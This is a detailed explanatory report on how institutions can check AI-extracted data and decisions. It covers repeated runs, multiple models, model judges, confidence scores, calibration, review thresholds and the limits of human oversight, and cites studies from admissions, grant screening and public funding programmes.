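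A single run was wrong on about 11% of the values on average, and about 40% of its errors recurred in all five runs. Comparing the five runs would have exposed the other 60%, but staff would have had to review at least 19% of all values. Up to 5% of the values on which the runs agreed would still have been wrong. If errors had been independent and equally likely on every value, fewer than one value in 10,000 would have been wrong in all five runs.

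Disagreement between runs is more informative. In a second task, the models answered yes-or-no questions about what ten articles on lab-grown brain tissue reported. On questions where two human reviewers agreed, the models' most common answer matched theirs 93.2% of the time when all five runs agreed, 65.0% when the runs split four to one, and 55.2% when they split three to two. This supports the part of Robison's advice about sending disagreements to a person.

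The rule also creates more review work for some tasks than for others. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two runs of one model on 50 legal judgments overlapped by 78.3% in the issues they identified, while two human experts overlapped by 88.1%. If an office sent every such difference to staff, they would have to review a large part of the work.

Robison warns that extraction can never be better than the OCR, so runs that use the same OCR text can agree on a wrong value. An office can make the runs more independent by scanning the page again or using different OCR software. Participants in the workshop also check the values on which the runs agree against the correct answers. An office that does this with its own documents will learn how often the runs agree on a wrong value.

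### Asking a different model

Using a second model removes some of the causes of error that repeated runs of one model share. In the brain tissue task, the majority answer from five runs of one model matched the reviewers 89.2% of the time, and the majority answer from five different models matched them 93.3%. The models also had trouble with different articles. On one article in the heart muscle task, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0% and Kimi K2.6 scored 94.3%. Where nearly all the models disagreed with the reference answers, Romanov and colleagues found several mistakes in those answers.

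Different models still share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company shared somewhat more of their errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models may be worse at catching each other's mistakes.

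How much is agreement between several models worth? Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a formula from survey statistics to convert a number of models into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. When nine models from seven companies judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, their errors had a correlation of 0.39. Their nine votes were therefore worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

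All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. Models with the same accuracy but independent errors would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, and in each of the three pairs of models with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies. The best single model did about as well as the panel or better, but an office would need reference answers to identify it.

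University documents may produce fewer shared errors than Kohli's sentence pairs, because a grade on a page is more definite. Many of the pairs were ambiguous, and the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed. However, even on pairs where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar result for ten other models, which together were worth 3.5 independent judges.

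Copying numbers is no longer the main difficulty for current models. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026), six models reliably copied numbers from research papers, but in one example several of them skipped the same rows, apparently mistaking them for side experiments. Two models reading Ana's transcript could likewise both leave out a course marked as a repeat while copying the other grades correctly.

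Some pairs of models share far fewer errors than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) gives four pairs as examples. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer in 2% to 47% of cases, depending on the pair. An office can therefore test several pairs on its own documents and choose a pair that shares few errors.

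When models disagree, the cause may be unclear instructions. In *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions* (2026), models extracted the reason police had stopped a driver. They disagreed on whether erratic driving counted as suspected intoxication or as a traffic violation, and so did the human annotators. A registrar will get similar disagreements if the instructions don't specify whether "credits" means credits attempted or earned. Clarifying the instructions fixes the problem for all later cases, while a majority vote would only hide the ambiguity.

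### Models as judges

A model judge rates a finished output. According to an AI4RA release note, Vandalizer includes one that scores extractions for completeness, correctness and invented content. Model judges are convenient because they need no second extraction and can also rate drafts and summaries, which have no total to recalculate.

A model that grades other models' answers tends to accept the errors it would make itself. Kim and colleagues used the answers of leading models to mark those of other models. The leading models overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they had made the same mistake. They also understated the accuracy of models better than themselves. A university that uses one model to grade another from the same company may therefore get an inflated score.

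Model judges can also overlook serious faults. Laban and colleagues found that a model judge missed much of the damage that editing did to documents in DELEGATE-52. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026), Thorne, James and colleagues tested whether a model detects faults in grant proposals. They took six real computer science proposals to EPSRC, a British research funder, and prepared 42 faults to put into them one at a time. They inflated budgets, removed key staff, set impossible timetables and deleted the explanations of abbreviations. For some faults, they instead changed the funder's call so that the proposal no longer fitted it.

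The model, gpt-oss-20b, reviewed each version in three ways: reading the whole proposal at once, reviewing it section by section, and acting as a council of five reviewers with different priorities, such as a cost analyst and a sceptic about methods. The overall detection rate, with half credit for partial finds, was 21.2%.

Reviewing by section had the highest detection rate, about 29%. The council's rate was 17%, the same as for a single reading, although it used far more computing. Its five members were the same model with different instructions, so they probably shared most of their blind spots. Repeated reviews of the same proposal also gave inconsistent scores. With the council, only 11% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between versions of the proposals, compared with 50% for the review by section.

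The detection rate depended heavily on the type of fault. It was 41% for proposals that didn't fit the call but only 6% for unclear writing. The model never flagged an unexplained abbreviation, perhaps because it could infer the meaning. It fully identified 29% of the budget faults and 8% of the faults in the team's skills or staffing. A research office that relied on these reviews before submission would miss most of these faults.

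The study covers one small model and six proposals from one university. Stronger models may find more faults, but Thorne and colleagues consider their detection rates an upper bound because some of the faults in the study were cruder than real ones.

The same study also shows that a model can judge reviews well when it is told which fault to look for. The researchers used three other models to decide whether a review had found a fault, and gave each one a description of the fault and the exact changes to the text. A person judged 50 of the same cases, and two of the three models matched that person every time. The reviewing model had to find the fault without this information.

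A model judge will be more useful if the office gives it reference answers that staff have checked. According to an AI4RA announcement, Vandalizer generates test questions automatically but lets users edit them and remove test cases. Unless users make such changes, software both writes and marks the test.

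## Deciding which cases a person must see

No office has the staff to review every output, so it needs a rule for routing, which means sending some outputs to a person and letting the others pass. The rule can send an output to a person when it fails a check or when two assessments of it disagree. According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), one person and one AI model score each admissions essay on a 12-point scale, and a second person reads it if the scores differ by more than two points. Other systems, like UC San Diego's transcript matching, use a confidence score, an estimate of how likely an output is to be right.

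### Where confidence scores come from

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token as it writes. Software can average the probabilities of the tokens in an extracted value and use the result as a score. A value with a high score may still be wrong. If OCR has turned Ana's B into a B−, the model will copy the B− and the score will be close to 1. Some suppliers also do not release these probabilities. Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, could not obtain them for GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

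An office can instead ask the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100. This works with any model, but the number is also generated text and may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found that the stated confidence of models that read images changed little when researchers replaced or removed the reasoning behind an answer, or when that reasoning expressed doubt.

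Agreement between repeated runs can also serve as a score. This score misses errors that recur in every run, and with five runs it can take only a few values, so many outputs tie.

The last option is a classifier, a small separate program trained on past outputs that people have marked right or wrong. It can use evidence from outside the model, such as blurred print, a value in an unusual place on the page or a second model's different answer. Unlike the other methods, it needs a set of checked outputs before it can work.

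### Calibration

Scores are calibrated if they match the share of outputs that prove correct. Of all the fields with a score of 90%, for example, 90% should be right. To test this, an office takes outputs for which it has reference answers, groups them by score and compares each group's average score with its accuracy. Here is an invented test on 1,000 fields:

| Score | Fields | Average score | Correct | Errors |
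|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 700 | 99.5% | 99.0% | 7 |
| 90% to 99% | 200 | 95% | 90% | 20 |
| Under 90% | 100 | 70% | 60% | 40 |

A common summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps between score and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

calibration error = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.35 percentage points

The fields in the top group are wrong twice as often as their scores imply (1% instead of 0.5%), and the office would pass these fields unread. The office should therefore check the top group separately. It also needs plenty of cases from that group, since seven errors in 700 are compatible with a true rate from 0.4% to 2.1%.

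To be useful, a well-calibrated score also has to rank right outputs above wrong ones. A system that is right 98% of the time and gives every output a score of 98% is perfectly calibrated, but the office can't tell from the scores which outputs to review. Researchers measure this ranking with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores get 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

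### Scores for data from invoices and forms

Two studies compared these scores on business documents, which, like transcripts, have many short fields and varied layouts. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) tested GPT-4o on invoices. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the Singaporean bank OCBC, tested Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on invoices and advertising order forms.

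| Source of the score | AUROC, Kumar | AUROC, Jin and colleagues | Calibration error, Kumar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.705 | – | 24.5 points |
| Stated confidence | 0.692 | 0.550–0.736 | 16.3 points |
| Agreement of five runs | 0.744 | 0.544–0.728 | 7.5 points |
| Trained classifier | 0.928 | 0.908–0.997 | 19.9 points; 3.4 after adjustment |

In both studies, the models' own signals were weak and the classifiers ranked outputs much better. Kumar's classifier was badly calibrated at first, but adjusting its scores to match a set of checked cases fixed this and barely changed the ranking. Poor calibration is therefore much easier to fix than poor ranking.

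Jin and colleagues also measured how many fields a bank could pass without review while keeping errors to at most 10% of those fields. With stated confidence or repeated runs, it could pass between 0.1% and 7% of fields. With the classifier and a second model, it could pass 49% to 72%. A registrar could hardly accept one wrong value in ten, and lowering the limit to 5% reduced the latter share to between 28% and 68%. Only 52% to 64% of the extracted values matched the reference answers, so more fields should pass with a more accurate model.

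Some claims about routing cannot be true given their own figures. Kumar reports that if people review the 20% of fields with the lowest scores, 99.1% of the rest are right. But about 27% of fields were wrong overall. Even if every reviewed field were wrong, about 7 of the other 80 in every 100 would also be wrong, so their accuracy would be at most 92%. The 99.1% may apply to a smaller group of fields with the highest scores.

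Goh and Mueller, who work for the software vendor Cleanlab, write that good scores let teams handle 1–5% of cases by hand and automate the rest. In their own test on documents with personal data, GPT-5 got 97.9% of fields right, but it got every field right in only 46% of documents. Even if the scores identified every error, a person would still have to review the other 54%. Highlighting the doubtful fields would save the reviewer from rereading the others.

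Larger models may give better confidence scores. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state their confidence. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer (0.105), but five models did worse than guessing.

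Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the two models in the bank's study, had the worst result, at 0.367. The bank's study may therefore underrate how useful a stronger model's stated confidence is. But answering general questions is a different task from reading a bad scan, where the model may have no way to detect its mistake.

Calibration also needs retesting for each kind of document. When Kumar applied the invoice classifier to shop receipts, it still ranked outputs well (0.858), but its calibration error was 23.7 points. Adjusting it with checked receipts cut the error to 2.5 points. Kumar suggests that about 165 local cases are enough, though the method described, five-fold cross-validation on 828 cases, would normally use about 660 for each adjustment.

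### When a review pays

Suppose an output has a probability p of being wrong, an error costs C, a review costs c, and reviewers catch a share r of the errors they see. Reviewing the output saves p × r × C on average, so it pays if

p × r × C > c, or p > c / (r × C)

If a review costs $3, an error costs $300 and reviewers catch every error, the office should review any output with more than a 1% (3/300) chance of error and let the others pass. If reviewers catch only 60% of errors, each review prevents less loss, so the threshold rises to 3/(0.6 × 300), or about 1.7%.

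In the invented test above, the top group has an error rate of 1.0%, so the office would accept its cases without review and check the other two groups. If reviewers made no mistakes, accepting or reviewing the top group would be about equally good.

In 1986 the statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed that factories compare the cost of inspecting one part with the cost of letting a bad one through (Baudin 2017). Under certain assumptions, it is cheapest to inspect either every part or none, which SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* calls the all-or-none rule. With a calibrated score, an office can decide separately for each AI output whether to check it.

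The formula leaves out the errors that reviewers introduce. If reviewers change one correct value in 200 to a wrong one, the threshold in the example rises from 1.7% to about 2.5%. An office with enough reference answers can account for these errors by testing different thresholds.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses software to convert reports of workplace injuries into standard codes. Alexander Measure's *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* describes how the bureau tested which cases to leave to the software. A panel of experts coded 1,000 cases. The bureau then tried each confidence threshold from 0 to 100%, using the software's code above the threshold and the human code below it, to see which mixture agreed best with the experts. The software alone agreed with them more often than the usual human process did on all five types of code, for example on 74.3%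 of occupations against 68.3%. Sending many cases to people would therefore have replaced many good codes with worse ones. However, the method treats all errors as equally serious, which is seldom true in a university.

### The cost of excluding someone

The threshold depends heavily on the cost of an error. The next table uses invented costs and assumes that reviewers catch 60% of errors:

| Error | Cost of the error | Cost of a review | Review if the chance of error exceeds |
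|---|---|---|---|
| Form in the wrong folder, found later | $30 | $3 | 16.7% |
| Wrong grade in a student's record | $300 | $3 | 1.7% |
| Qualified applicant rejected | $20,000 | $15 | 0.125% |

An office could let software file forms even if the software were wrong one time in ten. To let software reject applicants, the office would have to show that fewer than one in 800 of the software's rejections are wrong. By the rule of three, that would take 2,400 checked rejections without an error. Few offices will ever have that evidence, so a person should review every application the software would reject.

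An office that considers only the harm to itself will set the threshold too high, because most of the harm from a mistaken rejection falls on the applicant. Sometimes the body that sets the threshold doesn't do the reviews either. Catherine Mueller reports in *Hundreds of thousands of FAFSAs selected for identity verification* that in 2026 the US Department of Education screened student aid applications for fraud and selected about 300,000 for identity checks. Financial aid staff then had to do the checks.

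Wrong exclusions are also harder to correct than wrong inclusions, because a committee can reject a weak application but never sees a strong one that the software removed. A study of a national research funding programme in India shows that a single accuracy figure hides this difference.

In *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026) screened 959 proposals in two ways. A committee had sent 323 of them on to peer review. One method searched for keywords that people had chosen to reflect the programme's priorities. The other used a language model to judge whether each proposal's objectives fitted the call.

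| | Keywords | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded, though the committee selected them (of 323) | 68 | 175 |
| Kept, though the committee rejected them (of 636) | 115 | 96 |
| Accuracy | 80.9% | 71.7% |

The language model was 71.7% accurate, only slightly better than the 66.3% that rejecting every proposal would have achieved. It excluded more than half of the proposals that the committee wanted. Compared with the keywords, it would have spared reviewers 19 more unsuitable proposals but excluded 107 more suitable ones. It would be the better choice only if reading an unsuitable proposal were more than five times as bad as losing a suitable one.

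The result is weak evidence of what language models can do at their best. Nagarajappa and colleagues set up the model to be strict, with fixed rules that excluded any proposal containing certain out-of-scope phrases, and they do not compare different models or prompts. The model gave only a yes or no, so nobody could lower its threshold. The reference answers were one committee's judgements. But an office could easily set up a screening tool the same way and be reassured by its accuracy.

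Filtering by keyword would not have been safe either, since it rejected about a fifth of the selected proposals. Both methods rejected the same 495 of the 959 proposals. If the programme had discarded only those, it would have halved the committee's reading but might still have lost up to 68 suitable proposals. A tool like this is safer for setting the order in which people read proposals than for ruling any out unread.

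### Reimbursement claims in Portugal

Portugal's government has used routing on a much larger scale. One of its programmes repays citizens for energy-saving home improvements, such as new windows or solar panels. It received about 80,000 applications, averaging 11 supporting documents each, and reviewers had to complete a checklist of more than 80 items per application. Marques, Duarte and colleagues describe the system they built to help in *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025).

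GPT-4o reads the documents and extracts values such as the buyer's name and the invoice amount. Software then compares these values with the applicant's entries on the form, marking an item "No Verification Needed" if they match and flagging it for a manual check if they differ. About 10% of the documents were in formats the system could not handle, and it flagged those for reviewers to check.

The rule needs no confidence score, because the amount the applicant entered serves as a second reading of the invoice. If the applicant is honest, this check is fairly independent. A misread invoice will rarely produce exactly the amount on the form, so most misreadings only cause a false alarm. The rule does not catch forged invoices, because they will match the form.

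Marques and colleagues tested the system on 200 applications, with about 7,000 field checks. They found 88% of the outputs accurate and judged that reviewers could skip 76% of the checks. By their definition, the second figure includes both accurate outputs and those with mistakes a reviewer could recognise at once, such as a misplaced digit, so it should be at least 88%. They don't explain why it is lower, but the gap may come from averaging over different parts of the application.

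For routing, the most important figure is how often the system marked an item with a problem as needing no check. The researchers call such cases rare, but 80,000 applications at 35 checks each involve 2.8 million checks, so even one missed problem per 1,000 checks would mean 2,800 missed problems. In choosing a model, they gave priority to avoiding false alarms because these create work for reviewers. The formula would give more weight to missed problems wherever a wrong payment costs more than an unnecessary check.

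Reviewers' productivity rose by about 20% after the system arrived, much less than one might expect from the 76%, because the remaining checks and other tasks still took time. The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%, and reviewers' requests for clarification fell from 2.13 to 2.05 per application. Marques and colleagues take these declines as a sign that reviewers made fewer mistakes and became more consistent.

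They may be right, but a before-and-after comparison cannot prove it. The evaluation was already under way when the AI was introduced, so reviewers would have become faster and more experienced anyway. The later applications may have been simpler, or the office may have approved more of them, which would itself reduce appeals. Some later applicants may not yet have had time to appeal, since the system had been running for only a little over three months. Appeals would also fall if the system let more bad claims through, because applicants don't appeal when their claims are paid. To separate these explanations, the office could have randomly assigned applications to review with or without AI during the same weeks and had someone recheck a sample from both groups.

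### Errors with high confidence

Under every routing rule, a person sees only the outputs flagged as doubtful, so an error with a high confidence score enters the record unreviewed. Jin and colleagues give four examples in which a model's stated confidence in a wrong value was at least 90%.

The reviewers' results can't reveal such errors. In the invented test, 1% of the fields in the top group were wrong, and the office knew this only because it had reference answers for all 1,000 fields. Suppose a large college then changes the layout of its transcripts and the error rate in that group rises to 3%. Reviewers won't notice, because the number of doubtful cases and the errors among them stay the same. If 70,000 fields a year pass without review, about 2,100 will be wrong instead of 700.

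The remedy is to send reviewers a random sample of the passed cases as well. In a sample of 300 passed fields, the office would expect about three errors before the change and nine after it. If the error rate were still 1%, nine or more would occur by chance in fewer than one sample in 200, so finding nine would give the office good reason to stop and investigate.

Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026), in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, needed reference answers for data from 23 clinical trial plans. GPT-5 received three candidate answers for each item, one from a person and two from other models, and gave a ruling with a confidence score. Experts then reviewed the 40 rulings with the lowest scores and confirmed 35 of them. They also reviewed 24 of the other rulings, chosen at random, and confirmed them all.

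The low scores may have pointed to real errors. Five of the 40 low-scoring rulings were wrong, or one in eight, so at $3 a review each error found would cost $24. That is well worth spending if an error costs $300. But the samples are too small to show that the scores worked. If the scores had been meaningless, all five errors would still have fallen among those 40 rulings about 9% of the time. The 24 confirmed rulings are also consistent with a true error rate of up to about 12% among the rest. Babaeipour and colleagues estimate that their reference answers are about as accurate as those of two people working separately, but 24 cases are too few to establish that.

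The Department of Education uses targeted rules to choose which federal student aid applications colleges must verify, and it has also selected 2.5% of all applicants at random, according to NASFAA's *OIG Report*. A random group can show how many errors the targeted rules miss, if someone analyses the results. The department's Office of Inspector General found that the federal aid office had not monitored its selection process, and concluded that there was "no reasonable assurance" that verification found the errors that lead to improper payments.

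Fredman (2019) reports that the department began using a machine learning model to select applications in October 2018, and the share selected fell from 30% to 22%. That meant 900,000 fewer applications to verify. The model may have found the same errors with less work, or it may have found fewer errors. Which of these happened depends on how many errors remained in the applications it didn't select.

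Random samples are slow to reveal a new kind of case, so an office that expects one should send those cases to staff whatever their confidence scores. In 2020 the Bureau of Labor Statistics sent every injury report that mentioned "covid" or "corona" to human coders, however confident the software was. The bureau's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* shows that the share of occupation codes assigned by the software fell from 90% to 65%. The bureau then added the new cases to the software's training data, and for 2021–22 the software assigned about 92% of all codes. When a partner college changes its grading scale, a registrar could likewise send all of that college's transcripts to staff until they have checked enough to test the scores again.

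## When human review catches errors

Sending doubtful cases to a person helps only if that person notices what is wrong with them. Institutions usually take this for granted. Their reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. A person sees every output.
2. That person can tell when an output is wrong.
3. The person has enough time to check.
4. The person stays attentive even though errors are rare.
5. The person is free to overrule the AI.
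6. Therefore, human review catches the AI's errors.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight. It finds that policymakers rarely cite evidence that such oversight works, and concludes that most research suggests people can't do it reliably. The policies assume the five premises above.

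Human review removes an error only if a person sees the wrong output, notices the error and corrects it. Each step can miss some errors, and the losses compound. If a person sees 90% of the wrong outputs, notices half of those errors and corrects 80% of the ones noticed, review removes 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 36% of the errors.

### Seeing the output and seeing the error

The first premise is false if an office lets outputs with high confidence scores pass unread. Review can also be nominal. European data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", but Green points out that, read literally, such laws let any nominal human involvement avoid the restriction. A clerk who approves every case without opening it might be enough. A reviewer can also read every output without seeing the documents it is based on.

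Researchers have tested the second premise by planting errors in AI output. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. The doctors missed omissions about as often as false statements. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

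One reason for such results is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions and miss its errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
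|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment measured how people respond to advice they believe comes from AI, so its figures don't show how often radiologists make mistakes with a real product.

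Hiring decisions show a similar pattern. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés with simulated AI recommendations. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that people given racially biased recommendations chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, while people without AI chose candidates from each group at equal rates.

Reviewers may disagree about what counts as an error in some outputs. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of hiring, where the supplier of an AI system and the employer using it may define fairness differently. It is then hard to show that the AI has misled a reviewer, because nobody has established what the right decision was.

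### Time and attention

Estimates of how much time AI saves often assume that a quick review is enough. Navarro, de Quinto and Hernández (2025) tested seven models on a 29-field form at a university in Madrid in *Email as the Interface to Generative AI Models*. The best model filled 16 fields correctly and two incorrectly, and left the rest blank. The researchers allowed about 5 minutes for a person to check each form, compared with 15 minutes to fill it in by hand, and calculated a cost saving of about 65%. They did not measure how many wrong values a person finds in those 5 minutes.

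Time pressure may increase the size of errors more than the rate at which people accept bad advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The key question was whether the share was above or below 25%. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), the experts abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice. This happened about as often under time pressure, but their estimates were less accurate. The 7% figure understates how often wrong advice misleads people, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right.

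The fourth premise is harder to test, because an experiment with rare errors needs many cases. Studies of visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rayed luggage, have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Reviewers doing office work have little reason to stay alert. If an AI is 99% accurate, a clerk who approves everything unread will be right 99% of the time, and neither the clerk nor a manager will see much sign of trouble.

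In most experiments, errors are far more common than that. In *EduPanel*, about a quarter of the ratings that experts checked contained a planted error. If the same experts caught errors and raised false alarms at the same rates in an office where 1% of outputs were wrong, then in 1,000 outputs they would catch about four of the ten errors and object to 99 correct outputs. Reviewers whose doubts are nearly always wrong may well stop acting on them.

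A better AI can also lead a sensible reviewer to check less. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who weighs the time spent checking against the time lost to a missed error. Suppose it takes 5 minutes on average to find an existing error and 10 to repair it, while a missed error takes up 600 minutes later. Checking then saves time on average only while the chance that an error remains is above 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%. If the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the best checking time falls from about 12 minutes to 4, but the share of drafts that go out with an error stays at 0.85%. In this model, the office gets faster work but no fewer errors until the AI's error rate drops below 0.85%.

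The reviewer also has to know the error rate. Lijo tested this with an AI model as the reviewer and nine figures to check in each brief. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the model checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. People may behave differently, but a supplier's inflated accuracy claim could have the same effect on a registrar's staff.

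### Freedom to overrule

Staff may have permission to overrule the AI but find it easier to agree. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 2,784 Americans who checked carbon dioxide emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers controlled the suggestions and randomly varied whether the first three were right, whether participants could earn a bonus for good performance, and whether those who flagged an error also had to supply the correct value.

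Participants who had to supply the value accepted more wrong suggestions. Many offices create the same incentive by letting staff approve an output with one click but making them fill in a form to change it. The bonus had no consistent effect. Attitudes to AI, measured a week earlier, predicted performance better than demographic factors did, and sceptics caught errors more reliably.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would overrule a biased AI (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). It recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each made 12 choices between pairs of applicants. The human resources professionals chose whom to hire for a task of adding numbers, and the bankers chose whom to lend money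 to. Their pay depended on the results of an applicant they had chosen.

The researchers randomly divided the professionals into three groups. One group of 460 decided alone. Another 474 received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 received advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

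The professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. Those advised by the fair AI showed no preference for women but were still biased over nationality. Those advised by the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians, and they followed its advice as readily as the other group followed the fair AI's.

The professionals often overruled the AI. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute the results to algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice, rather than to automation bias. But the professionals overruled the AI partly to suit their own preferences, so the generic AI's bias still affected the outcome.

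A high rate of overruling is poor evidence that human review works. Green cites American studies in which judges regularly overruled risk scores, but often to detain people whom the algorithm had recommended for release. Green also cites European and British guidance that does treat overruling as evidence, warning that if people agree with an algorithm too often, regulators should consider the decisions fully automated.

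Reviewers can also lose trust over trivial faults. Marques and colleagues report that some of those who checked Portugal's claims for home improvements lost confidence in the AI after seeing errors, although these were typically minor mistakes or false alerts.

### Replies to Green

Green argues that oversight policies can do harm. A human reviewer makes it easier to adopt a system that nobody would trust on its own, and when the system fails, people blame the reviewer instead of the managers who chose it. Green would require a government agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get approval through public review before using it.

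Experiments may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks that matched their jobs, as they did in all four studies that found no bias.

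*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which researchers trained software to distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. The software did hardly better than chance, so the doctors were probably not copying the chatbot's text, but this doesn't show whether they noticed its errors.

The strength of Green's critique also depends on how easily staff can check the output. It applies more strongly to recommendations about admission or research quality than to extracted grades. Much of Green's evidence is about predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which a judge cannot look up the way a registrar can look up a grade. Explanations of AI advice tend to reduce people's over-reliance on it when checking the advice is easy compared with doing the task alone, according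 to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

Oversight may have purposes other than catching errors. *Better together* argues that fairness includes accountability and empathy, and a rejected applicant may reasonably want a person to answer for the decision. This is a good reason to make someone responsible for the decision, but it doesn't make that person better at finding errors.

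The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. An office therefore cannot use general results to determine how many errors its own reviewers catch. Despite these replies, it still needs the evidence Green demands, which it can get by testing its reviewers.

### Syracuse, San Diego and Portugal

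Syracuse University announced in November 2026 that it would use AI in undergraduate admissions. "AI does not admit or deny any student," its dean of admissions said, according to Higher Ed Dive. The admissions team reviews every application and makes every decision. But AI does the first review of transcripts, converts grades to a uniform scale, gathers information about the applicant's high school and drafts a summary for the file. Staff reading an application can also ask the AI questions about it.

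The dean's statement supports the fifth premise, since people are free to decide as they like. The second premise is more doubtful. Suppose a school grades strictly and the AI converts an applicant's marks to a 3.4 when the school's own key would give a 3.7. The admissions reader compares the 3.4 with other applicants' averages and prefers someone else. A person has made the decision, but using a wrong number. The reader would have to open the transcript and redo the conversion to notice the error.

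Syracuse tested the process on past applications with personal information removed. It could also test how the AI's summary and converted grades affect readers' decisions. Some readers would get the original transcripts without the AI's material, and staff would compare their decisions with those of readers who had both. If the decisions differed, staff could check whether the AI's version or the readers' own reading of the transcripts was wrong.

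The main concern at UC San Diego is whether reviewers have enough time. The university reports that its AI, which compares contracts with approved positions, cut review time from 120 minutes to 11 "in the reported workflow". At an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute, a person can read some 2,600 words in 11 minutes, fewer than many contracts contain. The reviewer may therefore be reading mainly what the AI has flagged, and could miss a dangerous clause that it didn't flag.

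UC San Diego's figures imply an 11-fold speedup in comparing contracts with a fixed list, which is large even for AI-assisted work. Lijo calculates that on GDPval, a test of professional tasks, the time needed to review every output limits GPT-5 to a 3.6-fold speedup. The gap doesn't prove that reviewers check too little, because comparing contracts with a list may be easier to speed up than most professional work.

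The university gives no error rate for contract review before or after the change. Lijo's method shows why it needs one:

break-even cost of an error = time saved per case / extra errors per case

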